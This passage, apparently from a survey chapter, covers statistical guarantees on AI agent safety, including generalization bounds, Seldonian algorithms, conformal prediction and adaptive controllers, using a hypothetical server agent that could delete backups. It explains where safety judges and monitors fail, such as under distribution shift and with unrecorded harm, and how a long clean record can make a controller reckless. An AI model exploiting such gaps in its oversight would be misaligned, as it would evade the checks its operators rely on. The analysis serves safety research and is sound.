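A bound is vacuous if it allows performance as bad as guessing or worse. To avoid this with large networks, researchers usually choose a P that gives higher probability to models with short descriptions. If a compressed model takes up b bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69b. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters.

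Finzi and colleagues bound the loss in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In their worked example, the average training loss is around 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound adds 1.8 nats to this, for a total of about 3.8. Guessing at random from 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. On the Pythia family of open models, both the loss and the bound improved with size. But the bound covers only the prediction of single tokens in contexts like those in the training data, not the quality of the text a model writes or any harm an agent does with that text.

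Two papers from 2026 come closer to measuring behaviour. Both start from an existing model and count only the bits in a small update to it, which requires that the original model not depend on the sample. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study models that learn from automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first train a strong model, then transfer its skill to a copy with a tiny update. The bound depends only on the final model, so the first stage does not loosen it. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the accuracy the trained model achieved.

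The theorem also covers a model that takes many steps in an environment, if the environment is deterministic or its randomness comes from a fixed source. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools, and the server agent works in that kind of environment.

Lamb and colleagues certify judges, which are models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They shrink the update to as little as 80 bits for a judge with 8 billion parameters. With a few extra bits for the encoding, the formula above gives an 80-bit update a margin of about 0.21 on their smallest dataset (792 examples) and 0.011 on their largest (300,567 examples). On the largest, the certified error rates were between 0.169 and 0.226, so most of each rate came from the judges' actual mistakes. A standard update method gave a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing,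 though its error on test data was 2 to 7 percentage points lower.

The certificate applies to one fixed system that generates the responses. A new system prompt or a different mix of users can invalidate it. The certified error rate also counts false alarms and missed dangers equally. If 5% of the server agent's commands were hazardous, a monitor that labeled every command safe would have an error rate of 0.05, well below a certified limit of 0.169.

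### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can avoid the union bound by testing the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it. Philip Thomas and colleagues used this idea in 2015 for high-confidence policy improvement, which limits the chance that a new policy performs worse than required. They extended it to other kinds of machine learning in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a preprint that led to a 2019 journal article. They call the resulting methods Seldonian algorithms.

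The user states a requirement, such as a hazard rate of at most 0.005, and a confidence level. The algorithm splits the data in two and uses the first part to choose a candidate. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's risk. If the bound meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the developer with 1,000 candidates picks one and tests it on 600 fresh commands. If all are harmless, the bound on its failure rate is 0.005, half of what the union bound gave with 1,000 commands per candidate. With only 500 fresh commands, the bound would be 0.006 even with no failures, and the algorithm would return "No Solution Found".

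An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also counts as Seldonian, just as an agent that refuses every command satisfies any limit on harm. When no solution is found, the preprint suggests returning to the existing decision method, if there is one, but acknowledges that some applications need a new decision every time. The test data are also fresh only for the first test, because a developer who adjusts a rejected policy and retests it on the same data is again choosing among candidates. If each test has up to a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe policy, the chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts could be as high as 50%.

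*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian method to language models that learn from people's judgements of their answers. It uses one part of the data to train a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound on that model's unsafe behaviour. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), however, a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

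### Disasters too rare to test for

A person who can supervise 1,000 commands a day would need more than eight years to supervise three million. Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

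Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and finding the last of those 23 would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. Developers of AI agents can likewise run many copies in fast simulations. But a person or program still has to decide whether each action was harmful, and the simulated tasks have to match the real ones.

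Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees a system run for some time without failure should give only even odds that it will run as long again. Similarly, after 1,000 harmless commands, the Beta(1, 1) server agent assigns probability 1,001/2,001 to the next 1,000 all being harmless. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed in the million hours before the test. Repairs make such confidence harder to justify, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. Retraining an AI agent raises the same difficulty.

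### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing cannot provide enough evidence, some of the confidence has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the system works. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states a few beliefs, and the analysis uses the worst prior consistent with them.

In the simplest version, by Bishop and colleagues, the expert is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most y with probability 1 − x. Before any tests, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next use is then

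y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

This is very demanding, because an expert who wants to claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure has to be 99.91% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Successful tests help quickly, because they rule out a failure rate of 1 and make other high rates unlikely. If the expert is 99% sure that the rate is at most 0.0005, 50 successful tests lower the worst-case chance of failure from 0.0105 to 0.00057.

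The worst-case estimate can never fall below y, though. Suppose the server agent's designer is 99% sure that the hazard rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and says nothing more. The estimate then stays at or above 0.001 however long the log gets, so if a hazardous command causes a loss of 100,000, the agent will never act without asking.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that the designer also assign a probability to the system having no faults. The agent can then act after about 36,500 harmless commands if that probability is 10%, or about 9,100 if it is 50%, compared with 100,000 for the 95% PAC bound. Most of this reduction comes from the belief that the system may be faultless, which no test can confirm.

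These figures are higher than those from the formula of Bishop and colleagues, which would let the agent act after about 5,700 commands in the 10% case. Their formula assumes that if the system has faults, the worst failure rate up to y is y itself. After a long log with no failures, a lower rate is worse because it is still plausible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that allows for this.

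The worst prior also depends on the claim, so the one that is worst for the chance of failure on the next command may not be worst for the chance of getting through the next million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that any error from using the wrong prior will make the assessment too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad add that even small departures from independence between tests can matter a great deal. The method guards only against what the expert leaves open, so it gives no protection if a belief the expert states is wrong.

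### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

A log that records only "harmless" or "hazardous" leaves out how close each command came to causing harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures that have not yet happened. For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows a given bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. They extend this line to make forecasts for rarer queries.

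Suppose the server agent's developer runs each test command many times in a sandbox and finds that the harm probability p is at least 0.0003 for the riskiest 1% of commands and at least 0.018 for the riskiest 0.1%. At these thresholds, −ln p is about 8 and 4, so it halves as commands become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving at this rate, it will be 2 for the riskiest command in 10,000 and 1 for the riskiest in 100,000, which means harm probabilities of 0.14 and 0.37.

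Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in sets of up to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Because its forecasts are too low this often, the method does not provide a bound with a chosen confidence level.

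In addition to the zero-failure bound's assumptions, extrapolation requires that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail and that this shape continues beyond the data. The experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They drew test and deployment queries from the same source and included no users who adapted their attacks to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make both added assumptions more realistic by fine-tuning the model so that its risk scores are easier to extrapolate.

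Importance sampling replaces the assumption about the tail with one about how harm arises. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then reweights that version's results to estimate how often the original would produce them. For a given query, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer. But the estimate can easily miss a kind of harm that the original can produce and the unsafe version rarely does.

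Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to doubt extrapolation for software in general. A bridge that can carry twice its normal load has a margin of safety, but software often fails on a specific combination of inputs, with no gradual increase in stress beforehand. If the server agent deletes the backups only when a folder has one particular name, extrapolating from the riskiest commands in a test set without that name may miss the danger.

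## Conformal prediction and risk control on exchangeable data

A bound on the server agent's overall failure rate does not help it tell a risky command from a routine one. Suppose the agent also has a model that estimates the probability that each command is hazardous. Even if nobody knows how accurate these estimates are, conformal prediction can use them to build sets of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate.

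### From scores to prediction sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them as calibration data. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure for a model that assigns probabilities to labels:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a case badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the label.
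2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, put every label with a score at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

For example, if a person has labelled nine earlier commands, some of them hazardous, their scores might be, in order, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. If α is 0.2, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. If the model then assigns a new command a 25% chance of being hazardous, "benign" scores 0.25 and "hazardous" scores 0.75, so the set contains only "benign". At 45%, the scores are 0.55 for "hazardous" and 0.45 for "benign", so the set contains both labels.

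The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the nine old commands and the new one are exchangeable, so are the ten scores of their true labels. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. (Ties can only raise the coverage.) It is at or below the eighth-smallest old score exactly when its rank among all ten is at most 8, which has a probability of 8/10. In general,

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

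This argument assumes exchangeability, so it fails if the new commands are harder than the old ones. It does not require an accurate model or a prior over hazard rates.

With α at 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label. The lowest error rate that n calibration cases can support is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for the nine commands and 1/1,001 for the server log.

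The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but the agent uses a threshold computed from only one. If the commands are independent and the scores are continuous, the true coverage of a threshold computed from nine commands has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 1,000 commands and a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 0.01.

### Coverage on average and in each case

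The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all the cases the agent might meet. Coverage in a rare group can be much lower. Suppose that 20 of the next 1,000 commands touch the backups, and that the prediction sets miss the true label 100 times, 84 times on the 980 ordinary commands and 16 times on the 20 backup commands. Coverage is then 90% overall and 91% for ordinary commands, but only 20% for the dangerous backup commands.

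Coverage can be even worse for a group defined by the true label. If one command in 1,000 is hazardous, a prediction set that always contains only "benign" has 99.9% coverage and misses every hazard. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nonetheless describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

A designer would prefer conditional coverage, meaning coverage of at least 1 − α for each kind of case. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. Their result applies when cases vary continuously, so no exact case recurs. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution, in almost every case its set must contain each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. *Conditional predictive inference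 with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) calls such a set trivial.

To see why, suppose two worlds differ only in a tiny neighbourhood of one command, where commands are benign in one world and hazardous in the other. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the data will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method behaves in nearly the same way in both worlds. To be valid in both, its prediction set for that command must include "benign" with probability at least 1 − α and "hazardous" with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 0.05, the set must contain both labels at least 90% of the time, even if the true world is simple and the model is excellent.

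In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) look for useful guarantees between the marginal and the conditional. One crude option is to raise the overall target. If a group makes up a share δ of all cases and has an error rate above α, the overall error rate must be above αδ. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of commands, the designer could therefore aim for 99.8% overall, but the sets would be much larger.

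Group-wise methods are less demanding, but the designer has to name the groups beforehand. The simplest calibrates a separate threshold for each group, so the rank argument applies within each group. Each group needs enough data of its own. If the log contains 20 backup commands, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee for them is 1/21, or about 5%.

The same idea works for groups defined by the true label. The threshold for including "hazardous" then comes only from the scores of hazardous calibration commands. The server log has no such commands, so the threshold is infinite and every set includes "hazardous". A log without failures can support a claim that the average error rate is low, but not that the model can detect hazards.

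### Conformal risk control

Missing the true label is only one kind of loss. In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos and coauthors extended the rank argument to others with a method called conformal risk control. The designer chooses a control parameter λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For example, the server agent might run a command only if its estimated hazard probability is at most 1 − λ, and otherwise ask. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration cases at setting λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

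(n R̂(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the cases are exchangeable and that the loss on each case never increases as λ rises. (The proof also needs a mild continuity condition, and some setting has to be cautious enough to meet the limit.)

The formula uses B, the largest possible loss, in place of the unknown loss on the next case. The ideal setting would be the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the next one, is at most α. This setting does not depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability its expected loss on the next case equals its expected average loss over all n + 1, which is at most α. The agent cannot compute the ideal setting, but the one it chooses is at least as cautious, because the next loss cannot exceed B. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss on the next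 case at the chosen setting is also at most α.

If the loss is 1 when the agent runs a hazardous command and 0 otherwise, B is 1. The log of 1,000 harmless commands has R̂(λ) = 0 at every setting, so the left-hand side is 1/1,001, the smallest risk level that the method can certify from this log. This is almost the same as the 1/1,002 for the agent with the Beta(1, 1) prior, and the similarity has led to Bayesian interpretations of conformal methods.

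The 95% PAC bound from the same log was 0.003, three times as high, because it must hold for at least 95% of logs, whereas conformal risk control limits only the average risk over logs. If one command in 100 is hazardous, the probability that a log of 1,000 commands contains only harmless ones is about 0.00004. An agent that gets such a log will run every command, at ten times the certified risk, but these logs are so rare that the guarantee on the average still holds.

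The condition on the loss excludes some natural measures of safety. If the agent asks before installing a security patch, the server stays exposed while it waits, so caution can increase the total loss. The proportion of the agent's executed commands that are hazardous can also rise if extra caution mostly stops benign commands. Here, the method limits the probability that the next command is hazardous and the agent runs it. If the agent runs only one command in 50, a limit of 1/1,001 allows about 5% of the commands it runs to be hazardous.

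### Choosing an action from a set

A prediction set still leaves the agent to choose an action. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a risk-averse user who wants a payoff that is high with probability at least 1 − α. For each case x, the user chooses an action a(x) and states a guaranteed payoff ν(x), subject to

P(payoff of a(X) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

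The goal is to maximize the average of ν. In finance, the payoff that a choice reaches with a given probability is called value at risk.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, a user who knows only the prediction set should use the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case payoff over the labels in the set. No other rule can guarantee more, because the true label could always be the one in the set that is worst for the chosen action without violating the coverage guarantee. The max-min rule's payoff is at least this worst-case value whenever the true label is in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

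With the original payoffs, the server agent acts if the set contains only "benign", with a guaranteed payoff of 10. If the set contains both labels, the worst payoffs are −100 for acting, −5 for asking and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. It also refuses if the set contains only "hazardous". The max-min agent therefore never asks, although asking has a higher expected payoff than refusing whenever the probability of a hazard is below 0.58.

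A second theorem shows that this user loses nothing by working with sets, if the sets are well designed. One such design starts with the best policy available to someone who knows the true distribution, and puts into each set the labels for which that policy's action yields at least the guaranteed payoff. The max-min rule on these sets does as well as that policy. The sets need not consist of the most probable labels, and they can give more coverage to cases where doing so lowers the payoff only slightly. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), approximates these sets with any predictive model and then adjusts a single number on calibration data. A bad model can lower the guaranteed payoffs but does not break the coverage guarantee.

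They tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays, with 70% of the images for training a classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They drew up the payoffs below with the help of an AI model.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

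If the set contains all four conditions, the worst payoffs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the max-min rule orders more tests. Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with a rule that maximizes expected payoff under a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. That rule had the highest average payoff but chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With α at 0.02, RAC did so for fewer than 10%, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower. In a test on films with α at 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations that the user would have rated 1 or 2, and its average payoff was 15% lower.

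The comparison depends partly on the payoff table. For a patient with a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of having COVID-19, taking no action has an expected payoff of 6.0 and ordering more tests has 5.6, so under this table taking no action is better on average. If the table understates the harm of missing a case of COVID-19, the designer could also correct the payoffs.

### Losses outside the set

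The max-min rule ignores labels outside the set, however costly they might be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace value at risk with expected loss. For a given action, let ℓ_in be the largest loss over the labels in the set and ℓ_out the largest over the labels outside it. If the true label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, the worst possible expected loss is

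ℓ_in + α · max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0).

In the worst case, the worst label inside the set has probability 1 − α, and the worst label outside has the remaining α if it is worse than the one inside. The best action minimizes the expected loss in this case.

When the server agent's set contains only "benign" and α is 0.05, the worst expected payoff is 10 − 0.05 × 110 = 4.5 for acting and 7 − 0.05 × 12 = 6.4 for asking, so the agent asks. The max-min rule would have acted. The agent acts only if α is below 3/98, the same cut-off as for a known hazard probability.

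But this calculation needs the set to be right with probability 0.95 for the particular command. That is conditional coverage, which no method can usefully guarantee. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and derive the rule for an ideal case with conditional coverage, but they then apply it to sets that have only marginal coverage. For a backup command in the earlier example, the set might be wrong 80% of the time. With marginal coverage, the average loss over all commands can still exceed the average of ℓ_in by at most α times the largest gap between ℓ_out and ℓ_in.

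Wang and Dobriban also design sets for this goal, with a method called Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction. They repeated the X-ray experiment with 20 random splits of the data. With the original payoffs converted to losses, their method had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning the worst possible action for a patient who is ill. They then multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten, so that taking no action on COVID-19 had a loss of 100 while ordering tests still had a loss of 2. RAC's average loss now rose sharply as α grew, while the new method stayed stable and made almost no critical mistakes. The new method also did at least as well as the alternatives in a toy driving task that required acting on uncertain detections of nearby people and vehicles.

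### A guarantee for each action

An average over cases also may not show how reliable each action is. Suppose the server agent handles 1,000 commands with 95% coverage. It refuses 900 because their prediction sets contain both labels, and such sets always include the correct one. All 50 misses are then among the 100 commands it runs, so half of those are hazardous.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guaranteed payoff to hold with probability 1 − α given each action the agent takes. Ordinary group-wise calibration does not work here because the groups are not fixed in advance. The prediction sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups, so recalibrating each group changes the sets and can then change the groups.

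Their algorithm gives each action its own threshold and fits all the thresholds together by minimizing a loss used to estimate quantiles. It repeats the fit for every label the new case might have, and keeps each label that falls inside the set fitted for it. They prove that, for exchangeable data, coverage given each action is at least 1 − α. However, the max-min rule on these sets is no longer guaranteed to match the payoff of the best policy that meets the requirement.

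Zhu and colleagues ran the X-ray task again with a 95% target.

| Measure | RAC | Action-conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage overall | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Coverage for one action chosen for a stress test | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Average number of labels in the set, out of four | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Patients with no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients sent for more tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |

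The new method brought coverage for the stress-tested action closer to the target but did not reach it. The gap could be due to chance in a small group of patients, or to the experiment using an approximate search where the theorem assumes an exact minimum. When the researchers made the action rarer in the calibration data, down to 0.1% of cases, its coverage stayed at about 93%.

The drop in critical errors is large, but the sets contained more than three of the four labels on average, so most were close to uninformative. The policy sent nine patients in ten for more tests, and a rule that tested everyone would have made no critical errors. The method did sometimes choose the other actions, and it was the only one in the comparison that ever chose quarantine.

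### Whether coverage is the right goal

Hullman and colleagues object that coverage has no clear link to what a decision maker wants. A user with calibrated probabilities can choose the action with the highest expected utility. A prediction set does not show which of its labels are more likely, so a user who wants to maximize expected utility has no single best way to act on it. With the threshold of 0.60 from the nine commands, the server agent gets the same set for hazard estimates of 41% and 59%. If the estimates are accurate, it should ask at 41% and refuse at 59%.

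People may also misuse a set by treating it as a list of everything that is possible, or by using it to confirm a judgment they have already made. An expert often knows things that the model does not, such as how a patient behaved during an examination, and the stated coverage does not account for this knowledge. Hullman and colleagues add that experiments have found only small benefits. In the setting most favourable to prediction sets, where images were unlike the training data, people were about 4 percentage points more accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top few guesses and their confidence values.

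They still see uses for prediction sets, because calibrated probabilities can take an impractical amount of data when there are many labels, and a set may prompt a doctor to consider a diagnosis that a single best guess would have left out. But they suggest that a designer could require a minimum payoff and maximize coverage, reversing the usual priorities. Kiyani and colleagues, for example, maximize payoff subject to a coverage requirement.

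The decision-theoretic work partly answers the objection by giving a definite rule to users who care about value at risk, a goal that Hullman and colleagues accept may be reasonable in medicine. Human misuse is also largely avoided with an automated agent, because its designer can set the rule in advance. But value at risk is a poor goal for an agent that might destroy the only backups. When the prediction set contains only "benign", the max-min guarantee is a payoff of 10 with 95% probability, whether a mistake loses 100 or 100,000. Wang and Dobriban's rule does account for the size of that loss, but only by assuming conditional coverage.

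A designer who knows the loss from each outcome could apply conformal risk control directly to that loss, instead of first targeting coverage. The formula then includes the loss from a rare disaster as B. If running a hazardous command causes a loss of 100,000, the lowest upper bound on average loss that the designer can certify from a log of 1,000 harmless commands is 100,000/1,001, or about 100 per command, while running a benign command gains only 10.

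## Conformal methods under changing data and changing policies

The server log supports a certified risk of 1/1,001 only if the next command is exchangeable with the 1,000 already in it. Exchangeability can fail because the world changes, for example when operators start sending harder jobs, or because the agent adopts a new policy, which changes the commands it runs even if the jobs stay the same.

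Nobody knows in advance how the world will change, so an agent facing changing data can only correct itself after mistakes. When the agent changes its own policy, it knows exactly how the new policy differs from the old one and can reweight the old data before acting.

### Correcting the error rate after each prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α of conformal prediction with a working value αₜ that moves at every step. The method makes a prediction set, observes the true label, and updates

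αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With a target α of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005, the value they use in their experiments, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The working value cannot drift far. Once it is below 0, the set contains every label, so the set cannot miss and the value rises again. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the value falls. The value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T steps it moves by γT times the gap between α and the actual error rate, and since the total movement is limited, so is the gap:

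|error rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of data, including one an adversary chose. With the figures above and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The error rate could be as high as 28% after 1,000 steps, and is at most about 12% after 10,000.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream. A method that output every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have 90% coverage. The bound also limits average coverage from above as well as below. If the model is never wrong, the working value keeps rising until the sets are small enough, or empty often enough, to miss 10% of the time.

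Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage and measuring it over two-year windows. Ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed for four of the stocks. For example, it did not cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% for all 12. It also stayed close to 90% on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, which Gibbs and Candès ordered by time zone to imitate election-night reporting. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage at each change of time zone.

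These results depended on a good score. When Gibbs and Candès scored predictions by raw error instead of error relative to the predicted volatility, coverage swung much more widely. A larger step size partly corrects this but also makes the prediction sets alternate between too large and too small. The method also needs the true label after every step, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed or batched labels as an open problem.

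### The conformal controller

An agent needs low losses more than it needs good prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to decisions. The agent has a setting b that makes it bolder as it rises. After each decision it observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the tolerated average loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. For the server agent, b could be a threshold on the estimated hazard probability. The agent runs commands with estimates below b and asks about the rest, and the loss is 1 if it runs a hazardous command.

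The guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe", meaning that there is a setting b_safe and a number of steps K such that, if b stays at or below b_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the data. K can be larger than 1 because a robot moving at speed, for example, may need several steps to get out of someone's way. The server agent runs nothing when b is 0 or less, so its b_safe is 0 and its K is 1.

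The proof starts by adding up the updates. If b_end is the setting after T steps, then b_end = b₁ + ηT(ε − average loss), and so

average loss = ε + (b₁ − b_end)/(ηT).

The average loss can be far above ε only if b_end is very low. But b can never fall below b_safe − Kη, provided that it starts no more than one step below b_safe. Suppose that it did fall below this floor, and take the first time. One update lowers b by at most η, so b must have been below b_safe for the previous K steps. The average loss over those steps was then at most ε, which means that b did not fall over the K steps as a whole. It was therefore already below the floor K steps earlier, which contradicts the choice of the first time. Putting the floor into the equation gives, for every T from K onwards,

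average loss ≤ ε + ((b₁ − b_safe)/η + K)/T.

If the server agent starts with a threshold of 0.03 and both η and ε are 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 4/T, so the agent can run at most 14 hazardous commands in its first 1,000 steps, even if its hazard estimates are worthless.

The bound does not set a minimum amount of work for the agent, and a safe setting may not exist. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a prediction set can always include every label, but a safe decision requires knowledge of the domain. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) also relies on a safe setting existing to control several agents without a central controller.

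Harm that nobody records counts as a loss of 0, so it makes the controller slightly bolder.

### A robot in a crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings of pedestrians. A simulated robot had to cross a crowded area from the same starting point to the same goal each time. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot's planner penalised closeness to people, to keep the average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. For comparison, another planner used adaptive conformal inference to draw prediction sets around the pedestrians' future positions and avoided those sets.

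| Planner | Learning rate | Time to cross | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (ignores people) | – | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | Yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | Yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | No |
| Controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | No |
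| Controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | No |
| Conservative | – | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

The prediction-set planner was slow because a wrong forecast about any pedestrian, even one far from the robot's path, made all the sets larger. The controller, by contrast, reacted only to people who came near the robot. Sometimes the planner's sets left no free path and the robot stopped, which was not safe here because pedestrians then walked into it.

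With a learning rate of 50, the controller kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above its target, but still hit someone. The theorem guarantees only the average distance, so the absence of collisions at higher learning rates is an experimental result from a single scene.

Two simulations tested the controller on problems where the total loss matters more than any single loss. In 1,000 runs of a factory robot picking items from a conveyor belt, the controller kept failed grasps at or below the 5% target on average and did as well as a method that was given the right speed in advance. In the other simulation, a stock trader using the controller stayed within a yearly loss limit of 25% even when its forecasts were worse than having no forecasts.

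### How much harm a long-run average allows

A long run without losses allows the controller to do a lot of harm later. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent takes 10,000 steps without a loss. Each step raises b by 0.01η, for a total of 100η. Each loss lowers b by 0.99η, so it takes about 101 losses in a row to return b to its starting value. The average loss is then 101/10,101, which is just below 0.01, and the agent has not violated its guarantee at any point.

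With an η of 0.01, the server agent's threshold would rise from 0.03 to 1.03 over those 10,000 steps. The agent would then run every command, however high its estimated hazard. If each hazardous command caused a loss of 100,000, a hundred of them would cause a total loss of 10 million.

A designer can remove most of this slack by capping b at a fixed value. The upper bound on the average loss still holds, because the cap can only make b lower than the sum of the updates would. If the server agent's cap is 0.03, four hazardous commands in a row bring its threshold below 0, and it starts asking about everything. But the cap also prevents the agent from becoming bolder if its hazard estimates turn out to be too high.

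Even with a cap, the controller detects a danger only after it causes a loss. If the first hazardous command destroys the only backups, making the controller more cautious afterward will not restore them.

### Reweighting data from an earlier policy

When the agent itself causes the shift, it does not have to wait for losses. Suppose that for each job the server agent can choose a slow command, which copies the files first, or a fast one, which works directly on the backups. The logged policy chose the fast command for 10 of the 1,000 jobs (1%). A new policy, optimised for speed, chooses it for 10%. If one in ten fast commands is hazardous and one in 1,000 slow commands is, the new policy raises the risk from about 0.002 to about 0.011.

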